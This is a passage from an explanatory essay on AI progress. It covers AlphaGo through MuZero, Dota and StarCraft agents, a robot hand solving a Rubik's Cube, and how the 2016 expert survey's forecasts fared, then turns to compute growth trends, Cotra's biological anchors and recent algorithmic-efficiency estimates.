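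Chess programs handle such sequences by searching through them. If a game allows about *b* moves per turn and lasts about *d* turns, there are roughly *b*^*d* ways to play it. That is about 10¹²³ for chess, where *b* is around 35 and *d* around 80, and about 10³⁶⁰ for Go, where *b* is around 250 and *d* around 150. A chess program can stop its search early and score the position with a formula, as Deep Blue did. Go positions seemed too complex for that, and the best Go programs played like strong amateurs.

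In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

### How AlphaGo combined search with learned networks

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used two kinds of neural network to reduce the search. A policy network narrowed the 250 possible moves to the few worth trying. A value network estimated who would win from the position alone, so the program didn't have to play out every line to the end.

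The policy network first learned to imitate human players, training on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the expert's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier work. A copy of this network then improved through self-play, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and beat the original in more than 80% of games.

The value network learned to predict the results of these self-play games. The researchers trained it on only one position from each of 30 million games, because successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result. When they trained it on whole human games instead, it memorised the results, with an average squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

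AlphaGo used the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through many simulated games. At each position *s* in the tree, the simulation follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*), where *u*(*s*, *a*) is proportional to *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move so far, *P* is the probability that the policy network gives it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1 and one move has *Q* = 0.50, *P* = 0.6 and *N* = 9, for a total of 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56. A second move has *Q* = 0.48, *P* = 0.3 and *N* = 1, for a total of 0.48 + 0.15 = 0.63, so the search tries the second move next. After eight more tries with the same average result, the second move's total would be 0.51, and the search would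 go back to the first.

When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of playing the game out quickly using a much cruder policy. It uses this average to update *Q* for every move along the path. After thousands of simulations, it plays the move it has visited most often. The search worked better when *P* came from the imitative network than from the self-play network, even though the latter was stronger. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

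Their paper describes beating a professional as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. DeepMind had an obvious interest in saying so, and the large survey of researchers discussed below can't confirm the claim, because the survey opened two months after the Lee match. But the claim is believable because AlphaGo was so far ahead of other programs. It won 494 of 495 games against them, and 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest, after giving it four free moves. The version that DeepMind spread over many machines ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. People may have been surprised partly because they didn't expect a company to spend so much on Go, rather than because they misjudged how hard the game was.

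### Removing the human games, the special design and the rules

Over the next four years DeepMind built three successors, each with less human help:

| Program | What DeepMind removed | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Records of human games | The AlphaGo that beat Lee | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, longer training | | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Features of the design specific to Go | Stockfish (chess) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
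| | | Elmo (shogi, or Japanese chess) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| | | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60–40 |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules, during search | AlphaZero | About level at chess and shogi, slightly ahead at Go |

AlphaGo Zero started from random play. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it used search during training to produce its own lessons. A single network gives both the move probabilities **p** and the estimated result *v*. In each position of a self-play game, the search turns **p** into a better set of probabilities, **π**, according to how often it visited each move. When the game ends with result *z*, training adjusts the network to reduce

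(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**

plus a small penalty that discourages memorising. The first term is the error in predicting the winner, and the second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. If the network gives a move 20% and the search spends 60% of its visits there, training pushes the 20% towards 60%. The next search then starts from better suggestions and finds better moves still.

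AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, and within 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee. It rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, then played new ones more often. It learned ladders surprisingly late, although human beginners learn these long chains of captures almost at once. The games researcher Jonathan Schaeffer said in Science News' *The newest AlphaGo mastered the game with no human input* that the human world champion was "a novice" compared with the program.

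Human knowledge had become unnecessary, and perhaps a slight handicap, but most of the improvement came from changes other than dropping the human games. A newer network design and the merging of the two networks each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master, which used the new methods but also human games, had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Its rating was 4,858, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee.

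AlphaZero dropped the remaining Go-specific design. For example, the earlier programs had used the fact that a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected, which isn't true in chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero used the same network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, because it used its network to focus on the most promising moves. Each side had a fixed minute per move in their match, so Stockfish couldn't save time for the hardest positions. AlphaZero's winning margin might have been smaller under other conditions.

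AlphaZero still relied on a perfect simulator of each game, which gave the search the position after each move, the legal moves and whether the game was over. For most real problems, nobody can supply such a simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third gives move probabilities and a value for each hidden state, so the tree search can run entirely on hidden states.

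Training requires the hidden state only to give correct predictions of the reward, the result and the moves that the search would choose, so the state doesn't have to look like a board. MuZero still got a list of legal moves in the actual position, though not in the imagined ones. It played 57 Atari games in addition to the three board games. With 200 million frames per game, as much play as DQN had in 2015, one version reached a median of 731% of the human tester's level. DQN's median was below 100%, since it had outscored the tester in fewer than half of its games. Sample efficiency had therefore improved a great deal in under five years, at least within Atari.

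A program could have a high median score across the Atari games and still fail completely at a few of them, and games like Montezuma's Revenge had remained hard. In March 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human baseline on all 57 games. It trained a range of policies, some to explore unfamiliar screens and others to score points, and a controller learned which to use in each game.

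### Thousands of years of Dota and StarCraft

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Unlike Go players, who can see the whole board, each team sees only the area around its own units. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per match, each from thousands of possible actions. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and the rest against older versions. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to nil.

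By then OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months, according to OpenAI. It had lost to professionals in 2018, and OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times more training compute. The game was somewhat simplified. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117 characters, its purchases followed hand-written rules, and it received the state of the game as about 16,000 numbers instead of a picture.

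OpenAI then let the public look for weaknesses in the program. Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against it and won 42. That is a more convincing test than one match against champions, although people abandoned 3,140 of the games the program won, some before play had started.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which players build an economy and an army in real time. It first learned from recordings of human games and then trained in a league of agents, some of which specialised in finding the others' weaknesses. The agents that beat two professionals in matches shown in January 2019 had each played up to 200 years' worth of StarCraft. By October 2019, a version with more human-like limits on what it could see and how fast it could act ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official European server.

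### A robot hand trained in simulation

A physical robot hand can't practice for thousands of years, because its tendons would snap within days. OpenAI instead used sim-to-real transfer, training the policy in simulation and then running it on the physical robot. But no simulation is exact, so a policy that has learned precisely how slippery a simulated block is may drop a real one.

Domain randomisation deals with this by training the policy in many simulations with slightly different friction, weights, sizes, motor strength and lighting. A policy that works in all of them has a good chance of working in the real world. In 2018 OpenAI used this method to train Dactyl, a system that turned a block to a series of requested positions with a five-fingered robot hand. With motion tracking, the real hand reached a median of 13 positions in a row before it failed, compared with a median of zero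 when the policy was trained without randomisation.

A Rubik's Cube was much harder, because the hand had to turn one face precisely without dropping the rest. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, made the randomisation automatic. Training starts in a single simulated world, and the program widens the range of each property whenever the policy performs well at the edge of the current range. The policy's network isn't given the cube's weight or stiffness, but it has a memory, so it learns to estimate them from its first few movements and adjust. Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs of this adjustment on the real hand, after training had finished and the network's connections no longer changed.

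The policy's training never involved a real cube. People often misunderstood what it had learned, which was only how to carry out the turns with the hand. An ordinary computer program worked out which turns would solve the puzzle. Cameras and a motion-tracking system followed the cube and the fingertips, and in the best results sensors inside the cube measured the angle of each face.

The hand made ten attempts at each level of difficulty. It succeeded twice (20%) on the hardest scrambles and six times (60%) on scrambles that needed about half as many moves. When it had to judge the angles from cameras alone, it succeeded twice on the easier scrambles and never on the hardest. It had practiced for about 13,000 simulated years, while BRETT had needed only about 15 minutes of real movement for each of its far simpler tasks. The hand showed that simulated practice could replace real practice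 for a very delicate skill, but even its better results included an 80% failure rate on the hardest scrambles, which is much too high for practical work.

### What 352 researchers expected in 2016

Between the Lee match and AlphaGo Zero, a group led by Katja Grace ran the first survey to ask a large sample of machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of many specific tasks. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the group wrote to all 1,634 researchers they could contact who had published at either of two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so that people with strong views about AI's future would be no more likely to answer. Those who replied were similar in region of origin to those who didn't, but somewhat more junior and less cited.

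Each researcher answered questions about four tasks chosen at random from 32, so only 24 to 52 people answered about each task. A task counted as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. This definition measures capability better than asking what labs will actually do, but it makes the forecasts harder to score because labs may not attempt a feasible task.

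The researchers asked for forecasts in two ways. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two wordings should produce the same forecast, but often they didn't. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the medians for each. For beating the best Go players after no more practice games than they had played, respondents asked for years gave a 50% chance within 8.5 years, while those asked for probabilities gave only 10% within 10 years and 25% within 20. For the LEGO task, asking for probabilities produced a slightly earlier forecast.

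The same happened with general capability, which the survey defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked how long it would take for the chance to reach 50%, the median respondent said 40 years, but when asked for the chance within 40 years, the median respondent said 30%. Asking about jobs instead of tasks changed the answers far more. Some respondents first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then the automation of all occupations. They gave the automation of all occupations a 0.01% chance within 20 years, while others gave machines that could do every task a 10% chance. These answers are inconsistent, because machines that can do every task can also do every job, so automating every job must be at least as likely.

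Grace and colleagues averaged the two ways of asking, which gave a 50% chance of such machines within 45 years, or by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years. The 50% date therefore depends partly on how they worded and combined the questions. Forecasts also differed widely by region, with respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expecting the machines in 30 years and those who had been undergraduates in North America expecting them in 74.

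The respondents mostly thought that other people expected too much of AI. Of the 74 who described the misunderstandings behind public worries about it, 13 said that people underestimate how far away AGI is, and two said that they overestimate it. The question was about people who worry, so few respondents would have used it to complain about excessive scepticism.

### Six forecasts, ten years later

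The tasks provide a better test of the researchers than the date for AGI, because most of the forecast dates have now passed. The dates in this table are the years by which the researchers' combined forecast reached 50%, counted from mid-2016:

| Task | Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 | Exact conditions met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outscore professional game testers on all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | 2025 | Agent57 beat the human baseline on 57 games in March 2020 | Probably, if 57 games can stand for all of them |
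| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2034 | AlphaGo Zero became superhuman, but after millions of games | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, from a video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, from data about units instead of video | No |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Learned policies were folding laundry by 2024 | Not shown for both speed and quality |
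| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 2028 | A robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 | Nearly: the distance was longer, and staff helped it after a fall |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its pieces and instructions, with non-specialised hardware | 2024 | No convincing public demonstration | No |

The Atari forecast shows how much scoring can depend on a question's wording. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) checked Agent57 against the original question. The Atari 2600 has hundreds of games, but researchers had picked 50 of the 57 tested at random from a list of suitable games, so success on these makes success on the rest likely. The testers weren't top players, but the question had asked only about professional testers. She concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible, about five years ahead of the forecast. *Scoring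 forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), a blog post from the research group Rethink Priorities, counted the same task as unmet. Grace's reading seems better, because the survey asked whether a lab *could* do it, and the remaining games pose no obvious new problem.

The race is the clearest case of robots achieving a physical task earlier than expected. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half marathon in Beijing and only six finished, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). The winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Operators had to guide the robots throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). A year later, more than 100 teams entered. Lightning, a robot built by the phone company Honor, steered itself and won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than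 the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds.

Another Honor robot ran faster, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but it was remote-controlled, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026). The organisers multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, so its time counted as almost 58 minutes. Associated Press' *A Humanoid Robot Sprints to Victory in Beijing* (2026) reports that about 40% of the robots navigated autonomously. Lightning hit a barricade in the final sprint and fell, and staff got it going again, according to ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026).

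Even with the fall, Lightning averaged under 12 minutes per 5 km, faster than any human has run a single 5 km race. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) reports that a different robot, Tiangong Ultra, ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in August 2026, against Usain Bolt's 9.58. Speed is clearly no longer the obstacle, but a strict judge could still ask for a 5 km race against the fastest people, with nobody allowed to pick the robot up.

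The researchers expected robots to master laundry six years before the race, and LEGO more than three years before it, but they had the order wrong. Running fast tires people, but it repeats the same movement and the only object to deal with is the ground. A shirt takes a different shape each time someone drops it, and a LEGO set may have hundreds of small parts that have to fit exactly. This is Moravec's paradox among physical tasks. Even specialists in 2016 seem to have judged difficulty partly by what is hard for a person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in 2019 were more optimistic about LEGO than those surveyed in 2016, so the forecast moved in the wrong direction despite three more years of progress.

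Over all 32 tasks the forecasts look better. According to the Rethink Priorities post, 10 had happened by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' probabilities. The post gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Making every forecast 1.5 times later raised the score to 0.26, and making them all 1.5 times sooner raised it to 0.29.

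By this measure the researchers had no strong general bias towards caution or hype. But their score of 0.21 was only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. The average also hid errors in opposite directions, because text and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. Judging a few borderline tasks differently, such as Atari, would change the score.

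### Narrow skills and a general method

Critics of these systems had a good case. AlphaZero's shogi network couldn't play Go well, as *Learning to Play* points out. The systems needed enormous amounts of practice. In the survey, Grace and colleagues estimated that Lee Sedol had played 50,000 games in his life, and AlphaGo Zero needed about a hundred times as many to beat the program that had beaten him. Small changes to a game could also ruin a learned skill. In 2017, researchers at the company Vicarious found that an agent trained on Breakout played badly when they moved the paddle slightly higher.

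OpenAI Five had to deal with changes of this kind because the makers of Dota regularly altered the game. Its developers modified the network more than twenty times and kept training it rather than starting again. They adapted it to a new version of Dota only eight days before the match with OG. This was impressive engineering, but the system depended on people to adapt it, whereas a human professional would have adjusted after reading the list of changes.

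Defenders replied that critics should judge the training method rather than the trained agent. A network that had learned shogi was useless at Go, but the same training procedure worked for both games with almost no adjustment, and MuZero extended it to Atari. OpenAI used the same software to train its Dota players and its robot hand. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers repeatedly solved problems that critics of earlier results could have called different in kind because they involved hidden information, rules the agent was not given, or physical friction.

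This reply seems stronger than the objection as evidence about pace, but it is much weaker as evidence about AGI. Every success came on a task that had a score a computer could calculate and that could be restarted cheaply millions of times. Growth in computing power made that kind of practice cheaper every year, but only for tasks that somebody could simulate. Few jobs come with a reliable running score or a simulator, so the method could work on every game and still not apply to most skilled work.

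## Computing power from the 1960s to 2026, and what it was expected to buy

AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million practice games in three days because Google had the chips to run them. For most of the history of AI, nobody could have paid for so much practice, and some researchers had long expected machines to match people soon after it became affordable. Their forecasts depend on how fast computing power grows, but people use "growth in computing power" to mean several different things.

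The best-known growth rate in computing is that of the number of components on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that this number was doubling every year on the most economical chips, and he expected that to continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years, which is what people usually mean by Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, so Moore's revised rate held for half a century.

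### Four growth rates

A buyer cares more about operations per dollar than about transistors. Operations per dollar is the number of additions and multiplications that a dollar's worth of hardware can do. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train one model, can grow much faster, because a company can buy more chips and run them for longer. The world's stock of AI chips limits how much computing all companies can do together. Analysts usually count this stock in "H100 equivalents", since a new chip may do the work of several old ones.

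| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1.4× | 2 years | 1971 to 2022 |
| Operations per dollar, AI chips | 1.49× | 1.7 years | Since 2023 |
| Training compute, leading language models | 5× | 5.2 months | Since 2020 |
| World stock of AI computing capacity | 2.6× | About 9 months | Year to November 2026 |

The first row follows from the two chips above. The second and third come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and the last from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson reported an earlier estimate that the stock had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, so its growth seems to have slowed.

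Computing power that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 32 (2⁵) in a decade, while computing power that quadruples every year grows by a factor of about a million (4¹⁰). Somebody who avoided Shannon's straight-line mistake but applied Moore's law to training compute would still have underestimated its growth over the decade by a factor of about 30,000.

Most of the growth in training compute has come from spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5× a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49× yearly gain from better chips gives about 5.2×, close to the growth in compute. The estimates cover slightly different periods, but better chips seem to account for only about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The other three quarters will continue only as long as companies keep multiplying their budgets, while chips can keep improving even if nobody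 decides to spend more.

### How researchers measured the training trend

Developers rarely publish how many operations they used. In OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the number in two ways. If they knew the design of the network, they calculated

operations = multiply-add steps per example × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data

The computing used to train a network can be estimated from its design. Each step in running the network is one multiplication and one addition, so the number of steps is doubled to count operations. The result is then tripled, because working out how to adjust the connections takes about twice as much computing as running the network. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, did about 0.7 billion such steps per picture and went through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times, so training it took roughly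 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. If the design isn't known, the estimate is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed that programs typically achieve, which is about a third for graphics chips.

In the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law would have given about a sevenfold increase. The result became famous, but the trend could not last, because ten years of it would multiply compute by about 40 billion.

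In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues studied 123 notable systems. They found that the computing power used to train them doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after that. From late 2015 they also saw a separate group of very large models, for which it doubled about every ten months. OpenAI's earlier trend line used far fewer systems and ended with DeepMind's game programs, which were exceptionally large for their time.

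Epoch AI now estimates growth of 4× to 6× a year, close to the six-month doubling. The largest training run it knows of is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the 3.4-month doubling had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest runs of mid-2025 would have needed about 10³¹ operations, tens of thousands of times more. *AI and Compute* was a good warning to people who were thinking in terms of Moore's law, but the trend it reported was a bad guide to later growth.

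### Dates from the size of the brain

Hans Moravec thought early AI had failed mainly because its computers were too weak, so he estimated how powerful they would need to be. In a 1998 article he began with the retina, whose job engineers understood fairly well. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ instructions a second in total. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he calculated that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

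His 1988 book had used a lower figure, 10¹³ operations a second. From this he predicted that the computing power for humanlike performance would be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He was right about the supercomputer and too cautious about the personal computer, since graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars passed that speed by about 2020. But no humanlike machine appeared in 2010 or around 2020.

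In 1999 Ray Kurzweil instead counted connections, multiplying 100 billion nerve cells by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020 and a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029. In 2020, $1,000 bought perhaps a hundredth of that speed, so the hardware came later than he expected.

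In 2009 Shane Legg, who had read Kurzweil and co-founded DeepMind the following year, wrote that human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. He meant roughly a machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can. He expected growth in computing and data to make learning methods that could use them more valuable, so that people would put more work into finding such methods, but he did not think hardware would produce intelligence by itself.

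Kurzweil's figure for the brain is 2,000 times Moravec's first one, but that is only about 11 doublings. An error of that size shifts the predicted date by 22 years if computing power doubles every two years, and by less than five if it grows fivefold a year.

### Biological anchors

The most careful forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by making the world economy grow about ten times faster. She asked when somebody could afford to train such a system, which takes far more computing than running it, whereas earlier forecasters had mostly asked when a computer would run as fast as a brain.

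She began by estimating how many operations training would need with the methods of 2020. She had no direct way to know, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. For the lowest, she treated training as one human childhood and youth. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, then 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, comes to 10²⁴ operations. For the highest, she assumed that training must repeat the work of evolution, and added up the activity of every nervous system in our ancestry over about a billion years, which comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

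That is a range of 17 orders of magnitude. Cotra gave only 5% of her weight to the lifetime anchor, which she also adjusted upwards, and 10% to the evolution anchor. She gave 65% to three estimates for a neural network about as capable as the brain, which differed in how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance, from seconds to years. She gave 10% to an anchor based on the information in the human genome, and kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts of computation would be enough.

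She then estimated what a developer could afford in each year. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and she assumed this would double every two and a half years. She assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP. She also assumed that better methods would halve the operations needed every two to three years.

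For 2040, these assumptions give a budget of about $180 billion at 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per dollar, which buys about 5 × 10³⁰ operations. Better methods would have halved the number of operations required about eight times by then, so this would be equivalent to about 10³³ operations using 2020 methods. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2040 is the probability Cotra gave to a requirement below 10³³. Repeating this for every year gave her a median of about 2052, and she thought reasonable assumptions could move it to anywhere from 2040 to 2080.

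In 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2052 to about 2040. She had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough, and that training it might not require feedback as slow as she had assumed. In a published discussion in late 2023, she gave a median of about 13 years, or 2036, for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. The shift from 2052 to 2036 therefore reflects a change in definition as well as a change in how soon she expected progress.

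Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attacked the method in a 2021 essay, calling it "the trick that never works" in the title. He argued that brains and computers use their operations so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how many one needs by counting the other's. Measuring the energy a bird uses did not show aircraft designers when people would fly. He also argued that a new method could suddenly cut the computing power required by a huge factor, and that nobody can extrapolate when someone will think of one. Moravec's supercomputer is a good example of why computing power alone does not determine the date, since it was powerful enough by Moravec's estimate but was still not a mind.

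Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that he used the report more as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. He argued that if even a very wasteful search would become affordable this century, it would be odd to be confident that AI will take longer. This supports using the anchors as a reason not to dismiss AI, but not as a reason to plan around 2052.

The report's figures of a $1 billion budget and 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar give 4 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest run of 2025, very close to the estimate for Grok 4. Its assumption about better methods was much less accurate.

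### The same ability for fewer operations

Algorithmic efficiency improves as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. In 2020 Hernandez and Tom Brown, both then at OpenAI, found that a network could match AlexNet at recognising pictures with 44 times less compute than in 2012, which means the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. No single test has lasted for language models, because new models soon score nearly full marks on any test used to compare them.

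Ho, Denain and colleagues proposed a solution in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They gave every model *m* a capability *C* and every benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, and fitted both to published scores with

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link the tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that merges many benchmarks, works this way. By comparing models of similar capability from different years, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level falls about sixfold a year.

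At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Over the six years from 2020, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 47,000, compared with about five under Cotra's assumption that it halves every two and a half years. The comparison is a little unfair to her, because it is easier to reach an old level with less computation than to reach a new one, and a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output. Even so, she seems to have greatly underestimated how fast methods would improve, which would have made her dates too late if everything else was right.

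Efficiency gains are also hard to separate from the size of training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations and makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. Researchers who did only small runs would barely notice its value. Some of the sixfold yearly gain may therefore depend on runs getting larger, and could shrink if they stopped growing.

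### Claude models under 10²⁶

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, contains data that AI companies normally keep secret. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These record-setting models therefore used less than a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model.

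Kaplan's explanation is that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his essay, adds that he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run. Anthropic had indicated something similar in a statement that Willison (2025) published in March 2025, which said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that future models would be much bigger.

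backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers all stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that it applies only to "most" Claude models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Anthropic may also not be typical. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, though he has an interest in thinking so. He also wants governments to regulate models from 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, which would bring more of Anthropic's models under the rules.

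OpenAI has published how well its models predict the next piece of text in the company's own code after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and only in smaller part to AI doing the research. The evaluation group METR attributes 80% of the past year's acceleration in AI research at Anthropic to AI itself, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli's own estimate is less than half, after allowing for growth in the computing power used for experiments.

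Prediction error can also miss improvements made after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, because reinforcement learning had improved them. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone judging by pretraining alone would have thought that OpenAI had made almost no progress in that time.

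### What this does to forecasts

Suppose some ability would take 1,000 times the compute of today's largest training run. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods stay the same, a developer reaches it in 4.3 years. If methods also improve sixfold a year, it takes two years. If runs stop growing and only methods improve, it takes 3.9 years, less than with growth in compute alone. A forecast that counts only training compute would show no progress in that case.

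The example makes favorable assumptions about efficiency, because it assumes that the gains carry over to abilities nobody has reached yet and continue without larger runs. It also treats the factor of 1,000 as known, although the anchors did not establish it. Still, leaving methods out makes the estimated date too late for any given requirement.

Kaplan's figures do not make chips unimportant either. He calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to test ideas and generate training data as well as for the final run. Tadepalli uses a simple model for this, in which

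software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, doubling only the compute for experiments makes progress about 37% faster, while doubling both researchers and compute makes it twice as fast. The exponents are a guess, but the model shows how more chips could speed up AI progress without any single training run getting larger. A company's total computing capacity is probably now a better guide for forecasters than the size of its largest run. Outside estimates of run sizes, including some of the recent points behind Epoch's fivefold trend, also need more caution than before.

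### Power, chips, money and text

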